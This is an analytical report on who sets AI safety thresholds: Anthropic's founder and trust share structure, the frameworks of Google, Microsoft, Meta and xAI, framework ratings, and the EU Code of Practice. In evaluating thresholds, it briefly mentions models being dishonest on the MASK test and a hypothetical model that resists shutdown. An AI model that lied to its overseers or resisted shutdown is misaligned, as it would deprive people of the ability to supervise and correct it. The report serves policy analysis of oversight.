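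The members of Founder LLC are the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, though some decisions require more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

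The number of votes carried by the single Class F share rises in proportion to the number of Class A votes. If Class A holders have 1,000 votes between them, the Class F share has about 1,004. If Anthropic issues enough new shares to double the Class A votes to 2,000, the Class F share has about 2,008. The founders can therefore raise any amount of money from the public without losing control.

Lichtenberg reports that a founder could donate 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote, and all seven founders have pledged to give away 80%. But founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they sell too many shares, quit, die or are removed for "cause".

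Class F insulates the founders from other investors but not from their own financial interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some stock options. At the offer price of $83, each holding is worth about $20 billion. A founder who keeps the pledge would still have about $4 billion, and the charities that receive the rest would also benefit from a higher share price. OpenAI's nonprofit also has a financial interest in the value of the company it oversees.

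### An investor who buys every Class A share

Suppose, hypothetically, that an outside investor holds every Class A share and wants to replace directors in order to loosen Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons. The investor can't vote on the trust's four seats at all. The result for the other three depends on the founders:

| Situation | Seats the investor could win |
|---|---|
| At least four founders vote against the investor's candidates | None, because 49.9% of the votes loses to 50.1% |
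| The founders can't reach a majority | Three, because the Class F votes follow the Class A votes |
| Class F has ended and the trust still holds Class T | Three, but probably over several years |

The seven founders are unlikely to deadlock, because seven yes-or-no votes can't tie. A deadlock would take an abstention, a vacancy or a choice between several candidates.

The end of Class F is more likely but would take about 18 months. The number of eligible founders in Founder LLC would have to stay below three for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Anthropic would take back the share without paying for it. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. If each of the three seats belonged to a different group, the investor would need three annual elections to win them all.

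Three directors are still too few to change a threshold. If all seven vote, four must approve, so the investor would have to persuade at least one of the trust's directors. The three could see board papers and argue for a change, but under the scaling policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes.

The example is artificial because the founders own about 1.7 billion of the Class A shares, which the investor would have to buy to hold every share. Founders who sold that many would probably have to leave Founder LLC. An outsider could therefore end the founders' control by buying their shares, but only if the founders agreed to sell.

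The same count of directors applies to management. To loosen a threshold, the three directors whom the founders elect need the vote of one of the trust's four, so the trust's directors can block any change to the policy by voting together. However, thezvi notes that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others, and how its rules differ is unconfirmed. If someone else has a say over that seat, the trust can be sure of only three directors, too few to block a change.

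Management may also influence who becomes a director. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have a fully independent nominating committee. Such committees usually recommend board candidates. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee, so an executive whom the directors oversee may help choose them. It is unconfirmed whether the committee also suggests candidates to the trust.

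### The case for shutting out shareholders

In its filing, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It tells investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its financial performance, and that it has already made such decisions. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at cyberattacks, and chose not to build image and video generators, to free computing power for research and safety.

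The best argument for the structure is that nobody can buy control of a dangerous model on the stock market. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it could make an unwanted merger, a takeover bid or the removal of directors more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. For a company worth over $1 trillion, a group of large funds that want faster growth is a more realistic danger, and Class F also prevents them from taking control.

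But it also stops shareholders who want more caution. Investors sometimes notice a danger that managers would prefer to ignore. Activist shareholders at Meta tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, but the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times. If Anthropic's public shareholders proposed a stricter threshold, four founders could defeat the proposal even if every other shareholder voted for it.

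The structure therefore makes Anthropic safer only if its founders are more cautious than its shareholders would be. They probably are now, since they left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI safely and have accepted costly delays. But nothing in the structure requires them to stay cautious, and the public can't replace them if they don't.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Anthropic has always had a way to override the trust. When it announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This was a reasonable precaution, because the trustees choose their own successors and might otherwise run the company badly indefinitely. But large investors could also supply the votes to weaken the trust if it conflicted with their interests.

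After reading the 2026 prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Other accounts of the filing support parts of this claim, reporting that Class E gives employees votes on limited matters and that the founders control 50.1% of general votes. Libnanews reports that the conditions for changing the Class T rules are separate from those for ordinary votes.

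It is unconfirmed how large a majority those conditions require and whether Class E votes count towards it. Class F votes alone are probably not enough. Delaware law normally gives each class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would damage that class's special rights, so the trust could block an ordinary attempt to weaken Class T. The founders and employees could get around this only if the charter already contained terms under which Class T changes or ends.

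Anthropic has planned for Class T to end. According to KSL, the company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if Class T passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. Those provisions are a weak safeguard for a threshold, since directors could argue that almost any release benefits the public.

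If thezvi is right, the power to override the trust has moved from investors to people who work at Anthropic, which removes the danger that Amazon and Google could vote to abolish it. Employees' Class E votes also depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes would personally lose the least money from a safety delay.

However, employees may not support a board that wants to stop its chief executive. In 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to resign. If the trust's four directors refused to approve a looser threshold at Anthropic, and the founders thought the refusal would ruin the company, employees who sided with the founders might be able to defeat the directors by voting rather than by threatening to resign.

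The trustees would know they could be overruled before they chose a director or gave any advice, so the power could make them more cautious about opposing the founders even if nobody ever used it. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing who can change the trust, by what majority and with how much notice to the trustees.

### Investors that are also suppliers

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which don't let them elect directors. If either company sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares become Class A and gain votes, but only within the 49.9%. The Tech Portal reports that each company's stake was worth over $100 billion at the offer price. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC also took part in a $26 billion private sale of shares that accompanied the listing.

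All three cloud companies also have long contracts to supply Anthropic. According to the draft prospectus, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic had agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. These contracts make up more than half of about $450 billion in cloud commitments over seven to ten years, and Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage".

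In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic and Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. The staff found that, to varying degrees, the cloud companies had received several kinds of rights along with their shares:

- Consultation rights, under which a developer has to discuss certain decisions with its partner.
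- Control and exclusivity rights, which can limit what the developer does or whom it works with.
- Access to information, including sensitive technical and business information that other companies might not have.

The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it expensive for a developer to change suppliers.

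These rights could matter for safety even though they carry no votes. If Anthropic had to consult a supplier before postponing a model, the supplier could object before the trustees or most directors knew about the plan. The supplier might also know better than an independent director how much computing power Anthropic was using and for what. But the staff were studying competition and did not examine whether a cloud company had influenced a safety threshold. Their study also predates Microsoft's investment in Anthropic.

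Anthropic depends less on any one supplier than OpenAI did on Microsoft in 2023. None of Anthropic's three cloud investors accounts for much more than a quarter of its cloud commitments, and it also rents chips from smaller companies. If one supplier withdrew, Anthropic would lose a lot of capacity but could keep operating.

The fixed payments give the cloud suppliers less reason to object to a pause, because they get paid whether or not Anthropic trains a model. But Amazon and Google would each lose over $10 billion on paper if a delay cut Anthropic's share price by 10%. Google also develops competing models, so it might welcome a delay. The three suppliers may therefore want different things.

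### Votes, contracts and the need for capital

Owners and suppliers can influence a threshold through votes or contracts, or because the company expects to need their money later. There is no public evidence that a shareholder vote has ever affected a safety decision at Anthropic. Neither the trust nor the founders are known to have removed a director or withheld a seat over a threshold. Votes could still have had an effect that outsiders can't see, since directors know who elected them.

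There is also no public evidence that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has used a contract to change a safety decision at Anthropic. The nearest examples, Microsoft's reported early release of GPT-4 in India and its 2023 job offers to OpenAI's staff, involved OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

The need for capital is harder to dismiss because the amounts are so large. Anthropic priced the offering's 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Together with the private sale, the offering raised about $105 billion for the company and $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold. The company's portion brings the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September to roughly $237 billion before fees. But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so about $660 billion must come from future revenue, loans or new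 shares.

About $70 billion of those commitments falls due within 12 months, or roughly $1.3 billion a week. If the payments are spread evenly, Anthropic would owe about $8 billion during a six-week delay like the one Amodei announced in November. It can use some of that computing power to serve customers while it waits. But if it lost customers because of a long delay, its revenue would fall while the payments continued.

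Investors also expect Anthropic to build models that can automate AI research, the only kind for which it still promises any delay in its scaling policy. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. A director who proposed a long delay to such a model would be asking the company to postpone what it had told investors it needed most.

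The clearest sign of commercial pressure is still Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause, which it explained by pointing to its competitors. The decision is direct evidence that competition changed a safety commitment, but only circumstantial evidence of pressure from investors, because Anthropic would have worried about falling behind even if it never needed to raise money again. The two pressures are hard to separate, since a company that falls behind will probably find it harder to raise money.

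The November postponement is evidence on the other side. Amodei delayed the next generation of models within weeks of the listing, when investors were paying close attention to the company. But Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion, so it could easily afford to wait. A delay when the company was short of cash and a competitor had a better model would be a much harder test of whether its directors could resist the people who finance it.

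## Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI: thresholds set by executives

Anthropic's directors must vote on every change to its thresholds. The safety frameworks of Google, Microsoft and xAI give their boards no vote on any of the four decisions, and Meta's announcement of its latest framework does not mention the board. Managers decide, but only Microsoft states which managers. At Meta and at SpaceX, which owns xAI, the chief executive also controls the shareholder vote, so directors would struggle to overrule him even if a framework gave them the power.

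The latest known versions of the four companies' frameworks all date from 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares only its name with OpenAI's later policy, is from February. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the company's Advanced AI Scaling Framework on April 8. xAI (2026) put its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework into effect on June 30.

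| | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta (from its announcement) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts thresholds | Not stated | Not stated, though internal and external experts advised on which risks to track | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who approves and changes them | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates | Not stated | Not stated |
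| Who applies them to a model | "The appropriate governance function" | Executive Officers or their delegates | Not stated | Not stated |
| What goes to the board | Not stated | General "board oversight", with no committee named | Not stated | Not stated |

### Google's unnamed decision-makers

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one could pose a risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less severe harm. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels so that staff know when a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

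If evaluators find that a model has reached none of these levels, Google deems its risk acceptable. If the model has reached one, staff develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For a critical level, they must also write a safety case. The "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model outside the company.

That function could be a committee, a single executive or a different group for each product. Version 2.0, from February 2025, gave examples, including the internal AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 has a new governance section, but it is three sentences long and gives no names. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review that mostly welcomes the update, calls the section thin. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body, if any, can halt a release independently of Google's executives.

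Whoever makes the decision has a lot of discretion. The biological threshold, for example, concerns help that adds expected harm "at severe scale", but the framework doesn't quantify "severe". The decision-makers may also consider whether a competitor's model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release would add little risk. OpenAI's framework contains a similar argument but, unlike Google's, requires the company to acknowledge publicly when it adjusts its safeguards for that reason.

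Google also decides how much risk to accept when it chooses how well to protect a model from theft. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends security designed to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. It acknowledges that state hackers might want such a model, but argues that defenders could adapt after a theft and that stronger protection would hold back innovation too much. This may be the right trade-off, but the framework does not identify who made it.

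### Microsoft's executives and their delegates

Microsoft staff first test a model's general reasoning, planning and programming. If it does well enough, they assess it more deeply and rate it low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous ability. In biology, a model rates high if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general science education in building a known weapon. Microsoft may release a model rated high or critical only after safeguards have brought the rating down to medium or low.

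Staff then write a recommendation, which must argue that the safeguards are adequate, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use the model securely. The Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. They must also check that staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. This check is valuable because it makes them responsible for the quality of the evidence as well as for the conclusion.

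The phrase "or their delegates" is the weak point, because Microsoft doesn't limit how far down the company an executive may delegate or reserve decisions about the most dangerous models for the executives themselves. Companies covered by the Federal Aviation Administration's safety rules have to state which level of management may accept which level of risk, and Microsoft could add the same rule in a sentence.

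Microsoft's framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, but it describes neither. A Microsoft web page on corporate responsibility quotes a remit, apparently that of the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which includes "responsible artificial intelligence" as well as sustainability, privacy, antitrust, trade and national security. A committee with such a broad remit can review policy in general, but the framework does not require executives to tell it when a model has crossed a threshold.

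Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for two of the five dangers it tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. An executive deciding what to do about a model that resists shutdown would therefore have no agreed threshold to apply.

Microsoft promises to pause both development and release if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. This is a stronger promise than most of its competitors now make. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. But the same Microsoft executives who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient would also have to order the pause.

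The framework also applies only to frontier models that Microsoft develops itself and to other companies' models that it has substantially retrained, using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. OpenAI's thresholds would therefore be the main check on an OpenAI model that Microsoft sells with few changes, although Microsoft's general AI rules would still apply. The reported early release of GPT-4 in India shows why this could matter, since each company may assume the other has checked the model.

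### Meta's new framework

Meta's April framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control. It applies whether Meta publishes a model's weights, sells access to the model or uses it only in its own apps. Meta promises to release only models that meet the framework's standards.

Meta's announcement uses "we" throughout and does not identify who decides whether a model meets the thresholds. Under the previous framework, which was at version 1.1 in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a leadership team could approve a release, ask for more testing or require stronger safeguards. The announcement does not state whether that team still makes these decisions.

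Meta now discloses more about each decision in a Safety and Preparedness Report, which gives the test results, the reasons for releasing the model and the limitations Meta has not yet fixed. In the report for its Muse Spark model, Meta concluded that the model lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk. Outside experts can check that reasoning without knowing who accepted it.

However, Meta announced the new framework and the report on Muse Spark on the same day, so nobody outside the company could have compared the model with the new standard before Meta declared that the model had passed. Anthropic's late security change before Claude Opus 4 raised a similar doubt, but that change at least needed a board vote.

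Staff are a possible check on executives at a company like this, because they know whether a published report matches the evidence. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### xAI's "risk owners"

The only role in xAI's current framework is "risk owner". Risk owners are responsible for reducing the risks assigned to them and watching for incidents. The framework does not identify them or make them responsible for release decisions. xAI "will only proceed" with a model if the risks are acceptable, but the framework does not assign that decision to any person or committee.

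In the previous version, dated December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) also made the risk owners responsible for periodic audits of whether the company was following the framework. They were in effect checking their own work, a task a bank would give to an independent auditor. The June version drops these audits and refers instead to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews". It also omits the December version's promise to protect employees from retaliation for reporting violations.

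### What xAI's numbers measured

xAI is the only one of the four developers known to have published numerical limits for releasing a model. The risk management framework that xAI (2025) issued in August 2025 promised quantitative thresholds, and the December version contained two:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- The model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

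xAI built the biology and chemistry test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and consulted other experts on which steps towards a weapon its models should refuse to help with. It did not explain who chose 1 in 20, or why that figure was better than 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

The figure looks like a risk threshold but doesn't correspond to any particular level of risk. Suppose an attacker needs answers to five restricted questions, and each attempt at a question has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting one:

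| Attempts at each question | Chance of an answer to a given question | Chance of answers to all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | About 1 in 3 million |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 11% |
| 50 | 92% | 67% |

The same model is therefore either very safe or quite dangerous, depending on how persistent the attacker is and how quickly xAI notices and closes the account. The assumption that repeated attempts are independent is also unrealistic, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. A 5% answer rate could mean that the model always answers one question in 20, and the danger would then depend on which questions those are.

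The rate also depends on the mix of questions. If a model answers 8 out of 100 restricted questions, its rate is 8% and it fails. If staff add 100 blunter questions, such as direct requests for a nerve agent recipe, and the model refuses them all, the rate falls to 4% and the same model passes. Staff might have good reasons to add those questions, but the change would have the same effect as doubling the limit. Silicon Valley Bank similarly got back within its limit on interest-rate risk by changing an assumption about deposits.

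The limit on dishonesty is harder to defend. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". This is slightly too strong, because developers rely partly on what a model reports about its own actions, and a model that often lies would be harder to supervise. But the test measures only a model's tendency to lie, not how much damage it could do. A model that lies 5% of the time and can break into most computer networks would pass, while a weak model that lies 60% of the time would fail even though it can do little damage.

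Neither limit was firm. The December framework allowed that a model's expected benefits might outweigh a risk identified in a particular test, but it did not specify who could make that judgment.

The June 2026 version contains no numerical thresholds. xAI now estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the result with "risk tiers" that include safety margins. This is an improvement in principle, because it assesses harm directly instead of relying on a questionnaire score. But xAI has not published the tiers or the margins, so outsiders cannot check which tier a risk falls within. With the earlier threshold of 1 in 20, they could dispute the number and try to reproduce the test.

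Meanwhile, the dangers xAI describes have grown. In December it reported that its models were less capable than a human professional at offensive hacking, and it relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests. By June it said frontier models could already give "meaningful uplift" to attackers trying to find and exploit weaknesses. It listed more safeguards, including filters and monitoring, but did not set a threshold for hacking ability.

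### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

A chief executive who controls the shareholder vote also chooses the directors, so their power to dismiss him means little.

Meta has two classes of shares. The public mostly owns Class A shares, which have one vote each, and Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B shares, which have ten. Based on Meta's 2025 filings, he owned roughly 13.5 of every 100 shares, which gave him about 135 votes to everyone else's 86.5, or 61% of the vote.

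Elon Musk had about 79% of the votes at SpaceX before it bought xAI, according to regulatory filings. The purchase and later share issues will have changed that figure, but he still controls the vote and, like Zuckerberg, is also the chief executive.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have about half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, but neither is chief executive. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. At Anthropic, the founders have a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters, but the trust elects four of the seven directors.

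Suppose a founder-controlled company has nine directors, eight of them independent. The founder wants to release a model that the company's evaluators consider too dangerous, and the board votes 8–1 to block it. The decision is legally binding on the founder. But the founder can replace all eight directors at the next annual election, or sooner if the company's rules allow, and the new directors can reverse the decision. The eight directors know this in advance, so most disagreements would probably end before a vote.

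OpenAI's directors lost their 2023 dispute with Sam Altman because the staff and Microsoft could take the company's work elsewhere. A founder with a majority of the votes can replace directors without any threat from the staff.

An independent director in this position can try to persuade or delay a founder, but cannot ultimately stop one who is determined to go ahead. A formal objection goes into the minutes, where a court or regulator may later read it. A block that lasts only until the next board election might still delay a release by months, which could be long enough to fix a safeguard. A director can also resign and publicly explain why, which would embarrass a founder who depends on customers, governments and scarce researchers.

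The best argument for founder control is that it also protects caution. A chief executive who can't be dismissed can postpone a profitable model while the share price falls, and no activist investor can force its release. This helps only while the founders stay cautious, which depends on one person at Meta and at xAI, compared with seven at Anthropic.

### The delayed Muse model

In September 2026, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Meta had held back a Muse model because of safety and security concerns. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the AI industry did not need a general slowdown. He could argue that companies don't need to be forced to hold back dangerous models if they do so voluntarily.

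Meta's delay is evidence in favor of letting executives set thresholds. The company was competing with several others that had stronger models, and no outside body is known to have ordered it to wait. Executives do not always put the launch date first, since those at OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted expensive delays in 2026.

The delay is weaker evidence that Meta's thresholds work. Zuckerberg is not known to have identified a threshold that the model crossed, and he may just have disliked the test results. A model can also be late for several reasons at once, and safety is the most flattering one to give. As with the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, whoever chose the delay can also end it. Meta could make the case much stronger by describing the delay in the model's Safety and Preparedness Report, with the original test results, the safeguards it added and the name of whoever approved the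 release.

### Two attempts to rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI completed in December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of what developers have promised. The researchers scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each framework and criterion, they published a score, the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

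Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also calculates that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance. The median company scored 20% for governance, a larger gap than in any other part of the frameworks. The researchers suggest that this is because developers can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still under development. Most developers could therefore improve their governance a great deal by adopting practices that other developers already use.

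Two missing roles explain part of the low score. The median company scored 0% on having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The researchers also found that most frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The current versions from Google, Meta and xAI have similar gaps.

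These scores are based on companies' documents, so they will underrate a company that manages risk carefully but writes little about it and overrate one that promises more than it does. The researchers acknowledge this, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Three of them, Siméon Campos, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, also co-wrote *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which supplied the standard. Readers who doubt that AI developers should imitate banks will therefore give the percentages less weight. All four companies have updated their frameworks since the researchers finished.

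The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including test results, safety incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. Microsoft was not among the nine. Five of the companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta but not xAI, also answered a survey.

| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
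|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | F |

Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute reported that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. The experts considered evidence only up to June 3, so they had not seen the June 30 framework, which requires an acceptable level of risk before public release.

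The two companies whose boards have a formal role in safety decisions, Anthropic and OpenAI, come first and second in every column, though OpenAI's overall letter grade is the same as Google DeepMind's. These grades don't show that board involvement made the two companies safer. Five companies are too few to show a pattern, and Anthropic and OpenAI also publish more about their models than the others do. The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so nobody can check how much the board's role affected the result.

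### The case for executive setting at a diversified company

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX could defend leaving thresholds to executives by arguing that a frontier model is only one of their many products, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't say. Their directors also oversee advertising, cloud computing, office software or rockets, and most joined the board for their knowledge of those businesses. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses of AI and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. That is about eight a day, and a board could take part in only a tiny fraction of them.

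Diversified companies also have large security, legal and audit departments whose staff don't depend on a single model for their jobs. At Microsoft, for example, experts independent of the team that built a model decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. A company that earns most of its money from other products can postpone a model without risking its survival, so its executives should have a weaker conflict of interest than those at a company that sells little besides AI models.

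The number of reviews is a good reason to delegate ordinary decisions, but very few of those 3,000 can have concerned a model near a catastrophic threshold. A board that approved the thresholds once a year, and then heard only about models rated high or critical, might consider a handful of cases. Boeing is also a large, diversified company, and its directors did not need to review thousands of engineering decisions, but they did need to know about the few that could destroy an aircraft.

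The argument about incentives is less convincing than it first appears. A diversified company can afford to delay a model, but the delay affects managers in every division that planned to use it. The company's other businesses also do not reduce the danger to the public. A finding about biological weapons is easier to overlook on a board agenda that also includes antitrust cases and data centres.

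Microsoft could fix most of this with a small change, because it already has named decision-makers, internal auditors and probably a suitable board committee. It could require the executives to send that committee their recommendation on any model rated high or critical before its release, and have the auditors report to the committee on whether it had received one for every such model. Google could do the same once it disclosed who its "governance function" is. At Meta and xAI, the same reports would keep directors better informed, but the founder would still choose the directors. Only someone the founder can't replace, such as a regulator or a court, could hold either company to a threshold that its chief executive wanted to ignore.

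## Laws and codes that say who must decide

The European Commission and California's attorney general can now penalise a developer that neglects catastrophic risk, even if its founder can replace the whole board. The rules they enforce mostly require a developer to have thresholds and a process for applying them. They contain much less about who inside the company must approve the thresholds, and none sets an acceptable level of risk.

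### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". Article 55 requires these companies to assess and reduce the risk but gives little detail. The detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), published on July 10, 2025, which sets out ten commitments on safety and security. The fourth and eighth most directly concern who decides.

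Under Commitment 4, a company must define "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and justify them in its safety framework. For the main dangers, the criteria must include risk tiers based on what a model can do, much like capability thresholds. Each tier must be measurable, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

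The main dangers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Microsoft signed the Code, but its February 2026 framework had no thresholds for harmful manipulation or loss of control. Unless Microsoft has given the Commission a fuller version, this omission is hard to reconcile with Commitment 4.

The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one company tolerates a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that its model causes a mass-casualty attack, and another tolerates 1 in 100. Both could define measurable tiers, add a margin and write a justification, although the second tolerates 1,000 times as much risk. The Commission could object that the second company's criteria are not "appropriate", but it could not cite a figure from the Code. The companies might not give it a figure either, because the Code accepts estimates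 such as "moderate".

### Who does what under Commitment 8

Commitment 8 requires a company to define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". It divides them into four roles, which resemble a bank's board and three lines of defence:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. A board committee or another independent body should do this.
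- **Ownership** means managing the risk and responding to serious incidents. It should go to senior executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** includes conducting risk assessments. It should go to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who "must not also be responsible" for research or product development.
- **Assurance** means checking that the whole process is adequate and reporting to the board or independent body. A head of internal audit could do this, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

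The Code distinguishes the "management body in its supervisory function" from the management body "in its executive function", terms that EU banking law also uses. In Germany these are usually two separate boards. At an American company, the supervisory function belongs mainly to the directors who are not managers, and the executive function to the chief executive and other senior managers. The supervisory side oversees how the company handles risk and receives assurance about it, while the executive side is responsible for managing and monitoring the risk. Both must ensure that the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. That duty could help OpenAI's safety committee, which has no publicly known staff of its own.

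A company that follows this division is presumed to have met its duty to define responsibilities, but it may choose another arrangement that suits its structure. The independent body need not consist of the company's directors, so OpenAI's nonprofit committee might qualify. If Jared Kaplan is still both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the company probably could not rely on the presumption if it gave him the monitoring role, because he also helps run research. Anthropic could name someone else or defend its own arrangement.

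Most developers fell short of the Code when it appeared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of its 12 companies had a central risk function coordinating all their work on AI risk. Seven scored 10% or less on whether they had people who could challenge management's decisions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes internal audit as one way to meet Commitment 8, because auditors can examine the company's governance as well as its models and can keep checking as both change. Auditors would catch a missing report to the board, but they would be less useful in a dispute over whether the board had accepted too much risk, because that is not a question about procedure.

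The division of roles was still unclear enough in October 2026 that the European Commission published a legal analysis of it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The analysis concentrates on the four roles because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and includes a detailed checklist for companies.

### Approval under the Code

Before a company sells a model in the EU, its safety framework must be "confirmed". The Code's glossary defines this as having "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The company writes those procedures, so it can require a vote of independent directors or the signature of one executive. The commitments themselves give only one example of board approval, in which a smaller company's board might approve the regular assessment of the framework.

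The same definition covers changes. A company must record what it changed and why, and give the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. This might not give the Office time to object. If the Code had applied when Anthropic loosened its security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company could have waited until the day before the release to send the new text.

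The Code does require more disclosure about decisions on particular models. Each company must send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and "how the decision to proceed" was made. The full report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale, though the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives a shorter interim version. Google and xAI have committed to sending these reports, so the AI Office may know which "governance function" approves Google's models and what xAI's unpublished risk tiers are. The public may not learn these details, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

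### Signatories and enforcement

By September 2026, 21 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta was not listed as a signatory. It must still obey the AI Act, but has to demonstrate compliance another way.

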